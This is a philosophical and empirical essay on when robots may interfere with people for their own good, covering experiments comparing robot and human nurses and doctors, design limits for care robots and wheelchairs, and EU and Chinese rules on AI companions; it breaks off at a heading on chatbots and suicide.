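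People may accept correction from a robot because they do not feel judged by it. Elder describes research in which students revised their essays more thoroughly, and with less resentment, when they thought the comments came from a machine. In another study, students with a robot language tutor made more mistakes at first and improved more later, perhaps because they were less embarrassed to try. Elder suggests that a robot can be a kind of cartoon of a teacher, which has the role but not the personal history that makes criticism sting, and that people might use it to practise being ashamed of the right things. These studies were about writing and languages, as Elder recognises, and moral criticism may work differently. They are also better evidence for letting robots correct people than for letting robots blame them. If the students listened because they didn't feel judged, a robot that told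 them to be ashamed might lose this advantage.

A more recent experiment, *We Don't Ask Such Things* by Mott, Smith and colleagues, compared ways for a robot to word an objection. In the videos shown to 200 online participants, a robot was helping two people, Sam and Riley, build circuits. While Sam was out of the room, Riley asked the robot to do something wrong. The four requests were to tamper with the codes for collecting their pay, cheat at the task, bully Sam, and play a harmless prank. The robot's objection was blunt, formal (with apologies and appeals to rules), chummy and indirect, or only a hint. Each participant saw every request and every style once.

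Participants thought the direct replies more likely to be effective. On a scale from 1 to 7, the blunt style averaged 5.17 and the formal style 5.13, against 4.63 for the chummy style and 4.05 for hints. They judged the formal style the most appropriate, at 6.14, but even hints scored 5.14, so participants did not generally think a robot should keep quiet. The results agree with an earlier laboratory experiment with 31 students. They also fit the distinction between correcting and blaming reasonably well, since the formal replies relied on rules and were the most polite. But the participants watched the robot object to Riley, and they might have been less tolerant if it had objected to them.

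A robot that gives a moral reason for refusing a command can inform the person without blaming them. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) asked people how they preferred a robot to reply to commands that varied in how wrong they were and how far they exceeded its abilities. The results suggest that robots should consistently mention the moral problem when they refuse. If someone tells a robot to throw a heavy box at a colleague and it replies only that the box is too heavy, its answer is true but leaves the impression that throwing a lighter box would be fine.

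Mott and colleagues also asked participants what else they would want to know about the robot in the videos, and several asked about its power. One wanted to know whether it had "any kind of authority over the two people", as a manager would. Another asked what accountability it had, and a third whether it reported bad behaviour to anyone. They had good reason to ask, because the robot keeps the scores and hands out the codes that Sam and Riley need to collect their pay. Riley could easily take a rebuke from the robot as a threat, even if its makers intended only a reminder.

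## Do people judge interference by robots and by humans differently?

Ho expects his readers to find it more awful when a robot stops Tom from ending his life than when Rachel does. Psychologists can find out how many people share this reaction and what causes it, but no experiment can show that it is right. A large majority might share it only because they are prejudiced against machines, and Ho could still appeal to Strawson if most people disagreed with him.

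The causes of the reaction matter more than how common it is. Ho attributes it to the robot's not caring about Tom. But people might also object because they expect robots to make mistakes, find robots strange, or don't know whom they could hold to account. If the reaction comes from doubts about competence, it does not support Ho's human-relative reason, and it should fade as robots improve.

### Forced medication

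*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) studied reactions to a nurse who medicates a patient by force. In the story, set in a Finnish hospital in 2035, a patient in compulsory treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told Lena, an experienced nurse, that the patient must take it, although Lena knows it is not essential. Depending on the version, she either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the order and respects the refusal. Other participants read about an advanced nursing robot in the same position. Each person read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten statements, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

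The first participants, visitors to a public library in Espoo, approved of forced medication less when a robot nurse carried it out than when a human did. But they rated the two about equally when the nurse respected the patient's refusal, so they did not simply rate robots lower regardless of what the nurse did. Three further experiments repeated the comparison and added a detail to the story.

| Participants | Detail added to the story | Human nurse's lead over the robot for forced medication, in points |
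|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Espoo | None | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | The nurse is competent, or makes constant mistakes | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 library visitors in Helsinki | The next day the patient is unchanged, or dies of a sudden illness | 0.56 if unchanged, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | The chief physician is a human, or an AI | About 0.7 on average |

The last figure is an estimate. The published contrast is 1.44, but its test statistic suggests that this is the sum of two gaps, one for each kind of physician.

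The gap hardly depended on the nurse's competence, so participants probably did not object to the robot only because they thought it was bad at its job. But they could have trusted it to give the right dose and still doubted that it could tell when to overrule a refusal, a skill that no version of the story mentioned.

The gap did not widen in the version with an AI physician, which took the last human out of the chain of command. It should have widened if people object to robots because no human is accountable for them. However, participants were not told who was accountable for either machine, so they could have assumed that the hospital was.

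The effect of unfamiliarity is less clear. General unease about robots should have lowered the robot's ratings even when it left the patient alone. But perhaps people find an unfamiliar robot alarming only when it uses force.

None of these experiments varied whether the nurse cared about the patient. Laakasuo and colleagues varied whether the nurse was likeable in a version with 403 participants, and the results were similar. But the likeable human was punctual and willing to work overtime, while staff liked the robot for qualities like its long-lasting battery. They studied competence rather than warmth because, they note, a robot's warmth is hard to manipulate. The University of Helsinki, in *Can robots have morals?*, nevertheless took the results to suggest that medical AI needs human sensitivity and empathy for patients to accept its decisions as they would a person's. That may be true,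 but the experiments didn't test it, since no participant read about a robot with empathy.

The wording may also have made the robot seem colder. Lena "decides" to medicate the patient, while the robot "calculates" that doing so is better. In the version about competence, she acts "against" the patient's will and the robot acts "regardless of" it, which sounds more indifferent.

The ten statements also mix two judgements that Ho keeps apart: whether the nurse's actions were morally right or necessary, and whether they were insensitive or inhumane. Ho thinks that Rachel and the robot were both within their rights, but that the robot's act was more awful. A participant who thought the same about the two nurses would give the robot a lower score. The scores therefore don't show whether people think robots have fewer permissions.

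People's own reasons do not distinguish between the explanations either. An anthropologist told 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, a story about forced medication by a robot nurse. An 83-year-old woman said that it felt "very cold". A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could at least ask the doctor what the order meant. A 91-year-old woman would accept a decision made for her benefit, but would be nervous if she noticed that the robot "only thinks about itself". This is almost the opposite of Ho's worry that the robot has no will at all. Two-thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the programmer responsible, and many insisted that the robot was not.

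### Insisting without force

*Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) adapted the story and did not find the gap. The 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about Lena, a nurse or a nursing robot, who cares for Mrs M. at home. Mrs M. has a physical illness but no cognitive problems, and she refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then either respects the decision or says she does not accept it and Mrs M. will have to take the medicine.

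Participants approved of Lena more when she respected the refusal (5.16 on a seven-point scale) than when she did not (4.54). Their approval did not differ significantly between the human and robot versions of Lena, whichever decision she made. Soares and colleagues had planned the study to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect that explained about 2% of the variation in ratings. The corresponding effects in the forced-medication experiments explained between 2% and 6%, so a difference of similar size would probably have been detected here.

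Several things could explain why it didn't. The human Lena also follows instructions from a medical AI system, which may have made her seem more like the robot. The participants were volunteers recruited through social networks and acquaintances, and Soares and colleagues excluded 317 of the original 841 for missing answers or inattention. But the most obvious difference is that this Lena insists without using force. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's views of care robots also depended on the method, such as whether the robot repeated a request or gave the medicine by force.

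This pattern fits poorly with Ho's view. His human-relative reason seems most likely to affect what someone may do when the interference is mild, but people judged humans and robots differently when the nurse used force and not when she insisted. The comparison is not exact, because this Lena gives an order, whereas the woman in the park leaves the man free to refuse her company again.

Participants in the insistence experiment also thought the robot slightly less warm than the human (3.98 against 4.28) and much less responsible for its decision (3.30 against 4.44). They rated the two as equally competent and trustworthy, and didn't find the robot's insistence less acceptable. This counts against explanations based on care or responsibility, though the 0.3-point difference in warmth may have been too small to show an effect. The result is also weak evidence about accountability, since people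 who don't hold a robot responsible may expect its owner or manufacturer to answer for it.

### Decisions at the end of life

In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants. The patients in their stories are in a coma or ask for help to die, so nobody overrules a refusal. If people still approve less of a robot's decision than a human's in such cases, paternalism cannot be their only objection to robots.

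In the basic story, Andy has been in a coma for five years and is very unlikely to regain consciousness. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or leaves it on. Approval for turning it off was 0.76 points higher for the human doctor than for the robot among 628 English-speaking participants, and 0.52 points higher among 301 Czech speakers. There was no significant difference for leaving it on. Participants generally approved more of turning it off, so the robot doctor received less approval than the human for the more popular choice, while the robot nurse had received less for the less popular one.

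Ho could reply that someone who ends a life should care about the person whose life it is. But this explanation is less convincing given other versions of the story, in which one doctor recommends turning off the life support and another decides whether to do it. Finnish and English-speaking participants approved most when both doctors were human. They approved less even when an AI only made the recommendation and a human, who can care about Andy and answer for what happens to him, made the decision.

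A further 830 participants read about a conscious, terminally ill patient who repeatedly tells the doctor that he does not want to suffer any longer. Human doctors again scored higher than robot doctors, by 0.43 points on average. The gap remained significant when the doctor gave a fatal dose of sedation, and lost significance only when the doctor withdrew the respirator. Even then, the human doctor scored 0.29 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70), which is compatible with no gap but also with one as large as in many of the other experiments. These results are less clear than the paper's abstract, according to which the gap disappeared when doctors gave a lethal injection or removed a respirator at the patient's request.

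Competence mattered more here than in the hospital with Lena. Laakasuo and colleagues found that people approved less of AI doctors than of human ones partly because they thought the AI doctors were less competent and less able to explain their decisions. Being able to explain a decision also matters for accountability, because a doctor who has to answer to a family must be able to tell them why she acted. These results need confirmation, since Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered the studies but call them exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently. In the University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*, Laakasuo says it is still a "scientific mystery" which decisions produce the gap in approval.

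### Earlier experiments on blame and minds

Researchers had been comparing judgements of humans and robots for several years, mainly in dilemmas about sacrifice. In an influential experiment that Malle and colleagues published in 2015, a human or a robot can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. According to Soares and colleagues, participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice the one, and blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing. Laakasuo and colleagues summarise the results differently, saying that participants blamed humans more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed robots about equally either way. On both accounts, people applied different standards to humans and robots. However, the case is not about paternalism, because diverting the trolley benefits other people rather than the person it kills.

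In later work by Malle's group, participants blamed a human military pilot more for disobeying an order to launch a missile than for obeying it, but blamed an AI drone about equally for either. Malle and colleagues suggested that people see the pilot as more firmly bound by the chain of command. This explanation depends on what people expect of someone in a particular role, not on whether the pilot or the drone cares about anyone. Role expectations could also affect judgements of nurses, whose duty to follow medical orders may make forced medication look more excusable in a human.

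In experiments that seem closer to Ho's concerns, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people disliked machines making moral decisions, including medical ones, and linked this dislike to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. However, they asked whether a machine should decide, not whether its decision was right, and the answers can differ. For example, a family might think it wrong to make a ten-year-old choose her grandmother's treatment without condemning her choice. Laakasuo and colleagues add that robots' lack of a mind cannot be the whole explanation, because people would then disapprove more of whatever a robot decides, and they do not.

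The evidence is mixed on whether people accept a machine's decisions more readily when it seems to have more of a mind. Laakasuo and colleagues report that Bigman and Gray's participants apparently became less willing to let a medical computer decide when it seemed to have more of a mind. In a 2019 study by Young and Monroe, people tolerated moral decisions more from machines with human-like mental capacities than from other machines, though still less than from humans. But a machine with more of a mind isn't necessarily more caring, so researchers would have to vary whether the robot cares to test Ho's explanation.

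### A test that would separate the explanations

Suppose a park employs human and robot wardens. A warden finds a man weeping on a bench and asks if he would like company. He tells the warden to go away. The warden sits down on the next bench and asks him twice more. Each participant reads one of sixteen versions, which combine the following details:

- The warden is a human or a robot.
- The warden feels real concern for the man, or feels nothing for him and stays because the park's guidelines require it.
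- In earlier cases, nine people in ten were later glad that the warden had stayed, or only five in ten were.
- A named manager hears complaints and has to put things right, or nobody does.

Two more versions, one with each kind of warden, leave out everything but the act, to measure the ordinary gap between human and robot.

If Ho's explanation is right, concern should raise approval of both kinds of warden, and people should assume that a human is more likely to feel it. The second condition is easy to overlook. Imagine that the human leads by 0.6 points when participants know nothing else about the warden, but by only 0.1 when the other details match. The remaining 0.5 must come from what people assume about humans and robots. Suppose also that concern raises approval by 0.5 points, a better record by 0.8 and a manager by 0.2. If participants think a human is 80 percentage points more likely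 to feel concern, and 10 points more likely to have the better record and to have a manager, the contributions are as follows, provided the effects simply add up:

| Detail | Effect on approval | Assumed difference between human and robot | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Better record | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Manager who answers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

In this example, people's approval of a warden depends most on a good record, but concern explains most of the gap in approval between human and robot wardens. A study that varied only competence could easily miss the effect of concern.

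The uncaring human warden is particularly useful because he resembles Victor, who stopped Tom hoping for an audience. If people judged the warden no better than an uncaring robot, this would suggest that care itself matters to them. If they still preferred the warden, they might think that being human is enough to give someone a reason to interfere, or they might just find robots strange. Comparing participants who live or work with robots with those who don't would help distinguish these two explanations, since robots should seem less strange as people get used to them. Researchers could also change the robot's looks, as the thesis *Do Cute Nursing Robots Get a Free Pass?* did for forced medication, but a friendlier face might also make the robot seem to care more.

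The hardest part would be convincing participants that a robot cares. Researchers have tried similar descriptions. In an experiment reported in *Mind in the Machine* (2018), 49 students met a small robot, and the researchers separately varied its supposed agency and its supposed capacity for experience. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), participants read statements about whether an imaginary AI assistant could act independently. Researchers running the park experiment would need to ask participants whether they believed the description, and whether a caring robot also seemed more competent to them. If it did, the details would no longer be independent.

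Participants should also answer separate questions about whether the warden may stay, how bad it is if the warden does, and who is responsible for any harm. If they blame the warden, they should explain why. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) used such explanations to identify people who thought that a robot was not a proper target for blame. Someone who gives a robot no blame for this reason has not approved of what it did. After judging one warden, participants could compare a human and a robot directly, as Ho's readers do, and decide which is better suited to stay.

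The experiment would not need to be unusually large. If ratings varied as much as they did in Soares and colleagues' study, about 420 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point increase in approval due to concern. Finding out how the man on the bench feels would be harder. Nearly all the participants in these experiments judged as onlookers, and only 11.5% of those who read about Mrs M. had ever needed care themselves.

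## What limits should robots observe in care and in emergencies?

The makers of a robot have to decide what it will do when someone refuses its help, usually before they know who that person will be. Ho proposes that a general-purpose robot be sold with paternalistic behavior switched off, and that its owner choose whether to switch it on and when to switch it off again. If a smoker bought such a robot, it would carry his shopping but would not hide his cigarettes unless he had told it to.

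By contrast, the robots in *I, Robot* follow the Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or to stand by while one comes to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first. The robot must therefore overrule anyone who orders it to leave them in danger, and its owner cannot change this.

Ho's rule is hard to reconcile with his view of suicide. He accepts that a robot may be justified in stopping Tom to save his life, but a robot with its paternalism switched off would let him die. Either the rule needs an exception for emergencies, or makers should sometimes build robots that do not interfere even when interfering would be justified. The paternalism setting also covers only the person who chose it, not her lodger or a stranger the robot meets in a park.

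### When the buyer is a care home

In a footnote, Ho treats special-purpose robots differently. If a care home buys robots to look after older people, he thinks the purchase can count as tacit consent to interference that is part of that work. People should still choose whether the robots may interfere in anything else.

But the residents have to live with a robot that the manager bought. Agnes, who is 84, moves into a home where a robot brings round the medicines. She came because she had broken her hip and could not manage her stairs, and no other home near her daughter had a free room. Moving in on those terms shows that she wanted care, but hardly that she consented to let a machine insist on anything.

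The home has some authority. It may lock the kitchen at night, and a robot may enforce that rule as a porter may. It has no similar authority over what Agnes swallows or when she goes to bed, and neither does her daughter while Agnes can decide for herself. So the manager can decide what the robot is able to do, but Agnes should choose her own settings within that range. Before she moves in, the staff should tell her about anything she cannot switch off. If she later becomes unable to make these choices, someone with legal authority can make them for her, guided by what she wanted before.

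The robot's "function" also needs to be defined carefully. If a manufacturer describes it as making sure that residents swallow their tablets, rather than just bringing them, it could claim that residents have tacitly consented to a great deal. It would be safer to list the actions each resident has accepted, such as reminding her twice or telling the nurse.

A machine can restrain people even if nobody decided that it should. Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, quotes a caregiver in a nursing home in Suzhou, China, where a company had tried out a robot that dealt with residents' urine and faeces. The residents had to lie still in a particular position, and the robot rubbed against their skin. In the end, the staff did the job themselves.

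### How robots support and harm autonomy

Protecting Agnes's autonomy takes more than leaving her alone. If she cannot reach the kettle, she is not free to have a cup of tea, even if nobody stops her. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, therefore asks how robots can increase a person's control over her life as well as how they can reduce it. On his account, an autonomous person needs a decent range of worthwhile options, certain skills and attitudes such as self-trust, and desires and values that are really her own.

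Robots could support a person's autonomy in several ways. Formosa describes Sally, an elderly woman who cannot get around by herself and wants tea while she reads a novel. Her robot makes the tea and brings it to her. If she had to steer the robot by remote control, she would have more control over it but less time for the novel, so the robot's ability to work unsupervised increases her autonomy. A robot might also encourage someone who has lost confidence, or help them think through a decision by providing information and pointing out a likely bias.

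There is still little evidence about how robots affect people's confidence. Formosa cites a 2019 review of research on robots and older adults, which found few high-quality studies but some signs that robots reduced agitation, anxiety and loneliness. He also cites a 2018 experiment in which people's self-esteem was lower after a robot rejected them than after it accepted them. A robot that can strengthen someone's self-trust by approving of them can presumably also weaken it by disapproving.

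Formosa lists five ways robots could do harm. They could take over important decisions, such as which calls are worth answering, and he thinks this reduces people's autonomy even if they agreed to it. They could let people's skills decline through lack of use. They could make people's choices less authentic, for instance by exploiting someone's anxieties to sell her things. They could leave people dependent on a company whose next software update might stop the robot from working properly. And they could treat people with disrespect, for instance by detecting that someone is depressed and using this to sell her an upgrade.

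A human carer could also take over Agnes's decisions or exploit her low moods, so most of Formosa's account applies to people and robots alike. It limits what robots may do even if Ho is wrong about the human-relative reason. The exception is Formosa's worry about social robots in general, which work by giving people the impression that they have feelings when they do not. He thinks that if this deception is unethical, it also disrespects people's autonomy. A robot that told Agnes it would be sad if she skipped a tablet would be feigning goodwill to change her mind.

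Philosophers also disagree about what makes a choice someone's own. On procedural theories, it depends on how the person arrived at the choice, for example whether they would endorse their desires on reflection. On substantive theories, the person must also act on the right values. If Agnes always deferred to her late husband and now wants the robot to plan her days, her choice may be autonomous on a procedural theory but not on a substantive one. A robot designed on the substantive theory might then push her to decide for herself, although she had asked it not to. This would be paternalistic even if it were meant to promote her autonomy, and it would require someone to decide which values were right for her. Designers therefore have good reason to prefer the procedural theory here, whatever its philosophical merits.

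Formosa borrows a distinction between designs that people opt into, designs they can opt out of and designs with no way out. An opt-in robot might give advice about clothes only when asked. An opt-out robot might call an ambulance after a suspected fall unless the person stops it within ten seconds. A robot with no way out might report its location to its manufacturer regardless of what anyone wants. Ho's rule makes paternalism something people opt into, but this is sometimes the wrong default, because a person left unconscious by a fall cannot ask for help. People also tend to rely uncritically on automated advice, so a robot that only gives advice may in practice determine what they do.

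### Relational autonomy

Many philosophers add that people become able to run their own lives through relationships with others and continue to depend on them, a view called relational autonomy. When Agnes had to decide about her hip operation, she talked it over with her daughter and an old friend who had been through the same operation. She relied on them, but the decision was still hers. Li argues that designers of care robots have interpreted autonomy too individualistically and should take such relationships into account.

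HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, an online guide to values in human–robot interaction, defines autonomy more strictly, as freedom of thought without the influence of outside agents, and separates this from being able to do things unaided. The separation is useful, because Agnes can need help with her shoes and still decide where to walk. But nobody's thinking is free of all outside influence, and by this definition her talks with her daughter would have made her less autonomous. Her autonomy depends more on whether she could question what others told her and still decide for herself.

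On the relational view, a robot's help may also do harm by reducing a person's contact with others. If a robot brings Agnes's meals, finds her glasses and chats to her in the evening, the staff have fewer reasons to come into her room. Each task may make her more independent, but together they may leave her with fewer people to talk to. The guide describes older people who came to rely on a robot for company and grieved when it went away. Participants in the focus groups that informed the guide considered excessive attachment to a robot always undesirable. That may be right if "excessive" means strong enough to crowd out other people, but someone with few visitors may reasonably be glad of the robot.

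Ho uses relationships to work out who may interfere with a person, whereas relational accounts of autonomy are about what she needs to govern her own life. Both approaches give designers a reason to build robots that bring people to her instead of replacing them, but neither gives her family the right to speak for her whenever she disagrees with them.

### From reminders to restraint

A robot in a home like Agnes's could interfere in several ways, from the mildest to the most severe.

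| Interference | What would justify it | When a person should take over |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding | The resident asked for it or accepted it when choosing her settings | When she tells the robot to stop and what she is neglecting could seriously harm her |
| Nudging | The robot does it openly, and it helps her to think about her choice | When the robot could influence her only by hiding what it was doing |
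| Withholding help | Helping would endanger someone else, or the robot is briefly checking that she knows the risk | When she has no other way of doing what she wants |
| Alerting others | She agreed to it in advance, or she is in serious danger | Straight away, because the alert is meant to fetch someone |
| Restraining | She is about to die or suffer serious injury, and no milder measure or nearby person can prevent it | Within minutes, after which the robot lets go |

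The order is only approximate. A call to the police can disrupt someone's life much more than a locked cupboard, and forty reminders in an afternoon can be worse than either.

Nudges, which influence a choice without forbidding any option or making it much harder to choose, vary the most. Formosa follows Thaler and Sunstein, who distinguish nudges that prompt people to think from nudges that work on them automatically, such as putting fruit at eye level. He considers the first kind less worrying and wants designers to limit the second. If a robot asks Agnes whether she has considered her swollen ankles, she can answer that she has. Waiting until she is sleepy, because she agrees to more at that hour, gives her no reason to consider or reject, and is objectionable even though the tablet is good for her.

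Goodwill does little to justify force, so the main reason restraint needs human control is that somebody has to judge whether it is warranted and answer for it afterwards. Miller argues that people in institutional roles have to make discretionary moral judgements, including whether an end justifies the means, and that existing robots cannot do this. Robots respond to physical features of a situation, and he doubts that these correlate reliably enough with moral ones. For example, sensor readings will be much the same whether a resident at the front door at three in the morning is lost or wants a cigarette.

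A better robot might learn to tell the difference, and Miller restricts his claim to existing machines. But Agnes's family could also hold the night nurse to account, asking why she locked the door and expecting her to have thought about it. A rule that a person must take over also depends on having enough staff, and the shortage that makes homes buy robots makes it less likely that anyone will come when a robot calls. Li cites a worldwide shortage of 5.9 million nurses, and a projection that the number of people aged 65 or over will rise from 703 million in 2019 to 1.5 billion in 2050.

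### Agnes refuses her tablet

Every morning the robot brings Agnes a tablet that stops fluid from building up in her body. One day she refuses it because her daughter is taking her to a concert and the tablet makes her need the toilet all morning.

The robot may ask Agnes why she is refusing and tell her what the tablet is for, unless she has already heard it many times. It may also offer to bring the tablet back after the concert if the prescription allows this. She might well accept, since her objection is to the timing. If she still refuses, it should put the tablet away and record the refusal. It may tell the nurse, provided Agnes knows that the home does this. It must not crush the tablet into her jam or hold back her breakfast until she gives in.

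The nurse can then come and talk to Agnes. On Ho's account, if he is really concerned about her, he has a reason to try once more that the robot lacks. More usefully, he can also ask the doctor whether Agnes could always take the tablet in the afternoon. But if she understands the risk and still says no, he may not force her either, even though people in the forced-medication experiments objected less when a human nurse used force.

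Two weeks later Agnes refuses again. She has a fever, thinks it is 1962 and tells the robot that the tablet is poison. Her reason for refusing no longer fits her situation, so the robot should not treat this refusal exactly like the last one, but neither should it conclude that it may now overrule her.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to presume that an adult can make her own decisions, and an unwise decision does not by itself show that she cannot. Anyone assessing her capacity must consider whether, at that time, she can understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision and communicate a choice. Agnes may therefore be unable to decide about the tablet but still able to decide whether she wants the window open.

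Suppose the robot notices 90% of refusals by residents with this kind of confusion and wrongly flags 10% of refusals by residents who are thinking clearly. If a tenth of all refusals come from confused residents, then out of 100 refusals it will flag 9 of the 10 from confused residents and 9 of the other 90. Half of the flagged refusals will come from competent residents. The robot is therefore reliable enough to fetch a nurse when it flags a refusal, but much too unreliable to give anyone a tablet against her will.

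The robot should therefore call the nurse at once and describe what it has seen, because a sudden change like this may be a sign of illness and matters more than one missed tablet. Until the nurse comes, it can keep the tablet out of reach and speak calmly to the woman, without arguing about the year. The nurse may find that she has an infection, and that the tablet can wait until a doctor has seen her. If she needs a medicine urgently, the people treating her should decide whether to give it. They should consider what she wanted when she was well and choose the least forceful method that will work.

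Ho says we may suspend the participant attitude towards people with dementia, as we may towards drunk people, because they cannot answer for what they do. If Agnes cannot take part in her relationship with the nurse as she usually does, its mutual expectations are a weaker basis for saying that he has more reason to persist than the robot. The nurse still has other advantages, since he knows her, she may recognise his voice, and he can be sorry if he frightens her.

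### Rescue against a person's will

In an emergency, a robot may not have time to fetch a person to help. Suppose a man slips into a canal and shouts at the approaching robot to keep away because he is afraid of it. The robot should still pull him out, because he wants to live and objects only to being rescued by a robot. If another person could reach him in time, the robot should leave the rescue to them.

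Tom's case is harder because he does want to die. A robot that comes across him cannot tell whether he has thought about it for years or is in a crisis that will soon pass. If it wrongly stops him, he loses some time and may be angry, but if it wrongly leaves him, his death cannot be undone. This difference justifies a short delay whether or not the rescuer has feelings, and it is the best ground for an emergency exception to Ho's rule. It does not justify keeping Tom under guard once someone has arrived who can listen to him and find out what he wants.

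A person's wishes are sometimes much less uncertain. After long talks with her doctor, a resident with advanced heart failure may have signed a decision that nobody should try to restart her heart. If her heart stops and the robot begins chest compressions to give people time to decide what to do, it overrides the decision she has already made. The home should give the robot access to such decisions, and the robot should follow them unless there is good reason to think that a decision is invalid or does not apply.

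The emergency exception therefore depends on urgency and uncertainty as well as on the size of the harm. An unhealthy diet may shorten a resident's life by years, but the staff have months to talk to her about it. A robot that treated every risk to life as an emergency would in effect be following the first of the Three Laws.

### Assistive robots that disobey

Joseph, who lives down the corridor from Agnes, uses a powered wheelchair with sensors. One evening he backs towards a flight of stairs he has not noticed, and the chair stops. It has overridden his command, as a guide dog sometimes must, but it has served his purpose, which was to turn round without falling.

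The next day Joseph wants to cross a wet lawn to look at the roses, knowing that the chair might tip over. Withholding help is fairly mild interference when a person can do the thing some other way, but Joseph can't. If the chair refuses to cross the lawn, it keeps him on the path as effectively as physical restraint would. For people who depend on a machine to move, its refusals are much nearer the severe end of the scale.

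The chair should therefore stop, tell him that the ground is slippery and go on if he confirms the command. It can go slowly and offer to call a member of staff to walk beside him. He should not be able to confirm a command to drive into a group of visitors, because that would endanger them. Nor should he be able to send the chair down the stairs by pressing the button again, because it cannot get down safely. If he really means to send it down the stairs, the situation is an emergency.

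Formosa also suggests that a robot could help people reflect by disobeying them. If it detected very strong emotion in someone's face, voice or breath, it might refuse a command with serious consequences until the person had calmed down. This could help someone who was about to send a furious letter. But people can feel strong emotion and still judge well, and a frightened woman may have an excellent reason to want the front door open now. If she cannot cancel the refusal, it is more than a nudge. A pause would be easier to defend if she had chosen it beforehand and could end it by confirming what she wanted.

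Joseph's chair also shows that the tight human control Miller calls for could belong to the maker rather than the user. A chair that always obeys its maker's safety rules is under human control, but if the maker barred it from all lawns to avoid being sued, the company would be controlling where Joseph went.

### Laws and standards in 2026

Few existing rules deal directly with robots that overrule people for their own good. The nearest rule in the European Union is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if people make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also prohibits systems that exploit weaknesses due to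 age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if this distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, such harm.

Article 5's condition about harm leaves a gap in care. A robot that tricked Agnes into taking the right tablet would deceive her and override her choice, but it might well do her no significant harm. Article 5 would then not prohibit the trick, though other laws on consent to treatment might. The article supports limits on manipulation, but it does not depend on Ho's argument, because the trick would be just as objectionable if a human nurse played it.

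Standards cover some of the rest, though Formosa noted in 2021 that most regulation in this field still took the form of voluntary guidelines. One of his examples is BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016. It treats people, not robots, as the responsible agents and recommends that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. This would help Agnes's family to make a complaint, and it addresses the worry about robots that nobody can hold to account. The engineers' association IEEE set up a project, P7008, to write a standard for ethical nudging. The project defines nudges to include hidden as well as open suggestions and manipulations, which covers much more than Thaler and Sunstein's example of placing fruit at eye level. Permission for one kind of nudge should not extend to the others.

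China has gone further with AI that imitates human company. In April 2026, five government bodies issued interim rules on human-like interaction services, which came into force on 15 July. The rules cover services for the public that simulate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules exclude customer service and work assistants, among other things. They would probably cover a robot that kept Agnes company, but not one that only delivered medicines. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots because of the rules.

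The final rules are close to Ho's verdict about the weeping man in the park. If a user asks to leave, for example by voice, the provider must promptly stop the service and may not continue the conversation to hold the user back. But if a user clearly shows that his life is in danger, such as by attempting suicide, the provider must intervene with suitable help and promptly contact his guardian or emergency contact. So if a suicidal man tells a companion to stop, it should stop talking and contact someone, much as Ho thinks the robot in the park may.

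The rules do not require a human to take over the conversation. The December 2025 draft did require this when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, and it also required contacting the user's guardian or emergency contact. Under the draft, providers' safety assessments had to cover human takeovers. In the final version, the assessment requirement covers how providers identify, respond to and intervene in users' crises, but does not mention takeovers. Providers must still employ suitable staff to manage content, but the rules do not require those staff to speak to a user in crisis.

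The draft also prohibited services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The final rules prohibit virtual relatives and partners only for minors, and require providers to guide older users, warn them of risks and respond to their requests for help. A robot could therefore speak to Agnes in her late husband's voice, as long as it did not manipulate her, make her emotionally dependent or break any other rule. Ho's argument supports the stricter draft. Agnes's husband had the standing to press her to take her tablets because of their relationship, and a robot that imitated him would be relying on his standing to do the same.

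The relational argument also supports the rule that users may leave when they like, and the bans on fostering emotional dependence and damaging users' relationships with other people. It supports the duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI, so that nobody mistakes imitation for goodwill. The ban on encouraging suicide and the duty to notice a crisis are justified by safety alone, because they would matter just as much if the companion were human. The required reminder after every two hours of continuous use is also justified by safety alone, because it is meant to limit overuse.

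Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is a modest 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), for a violation that endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would matter more to a large company. Physical robots raise further problems, and according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), the industry ministry has separately issued a system of standards for humanoid robots that covers physical safety and responsibility.

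### Chatbots and suicide

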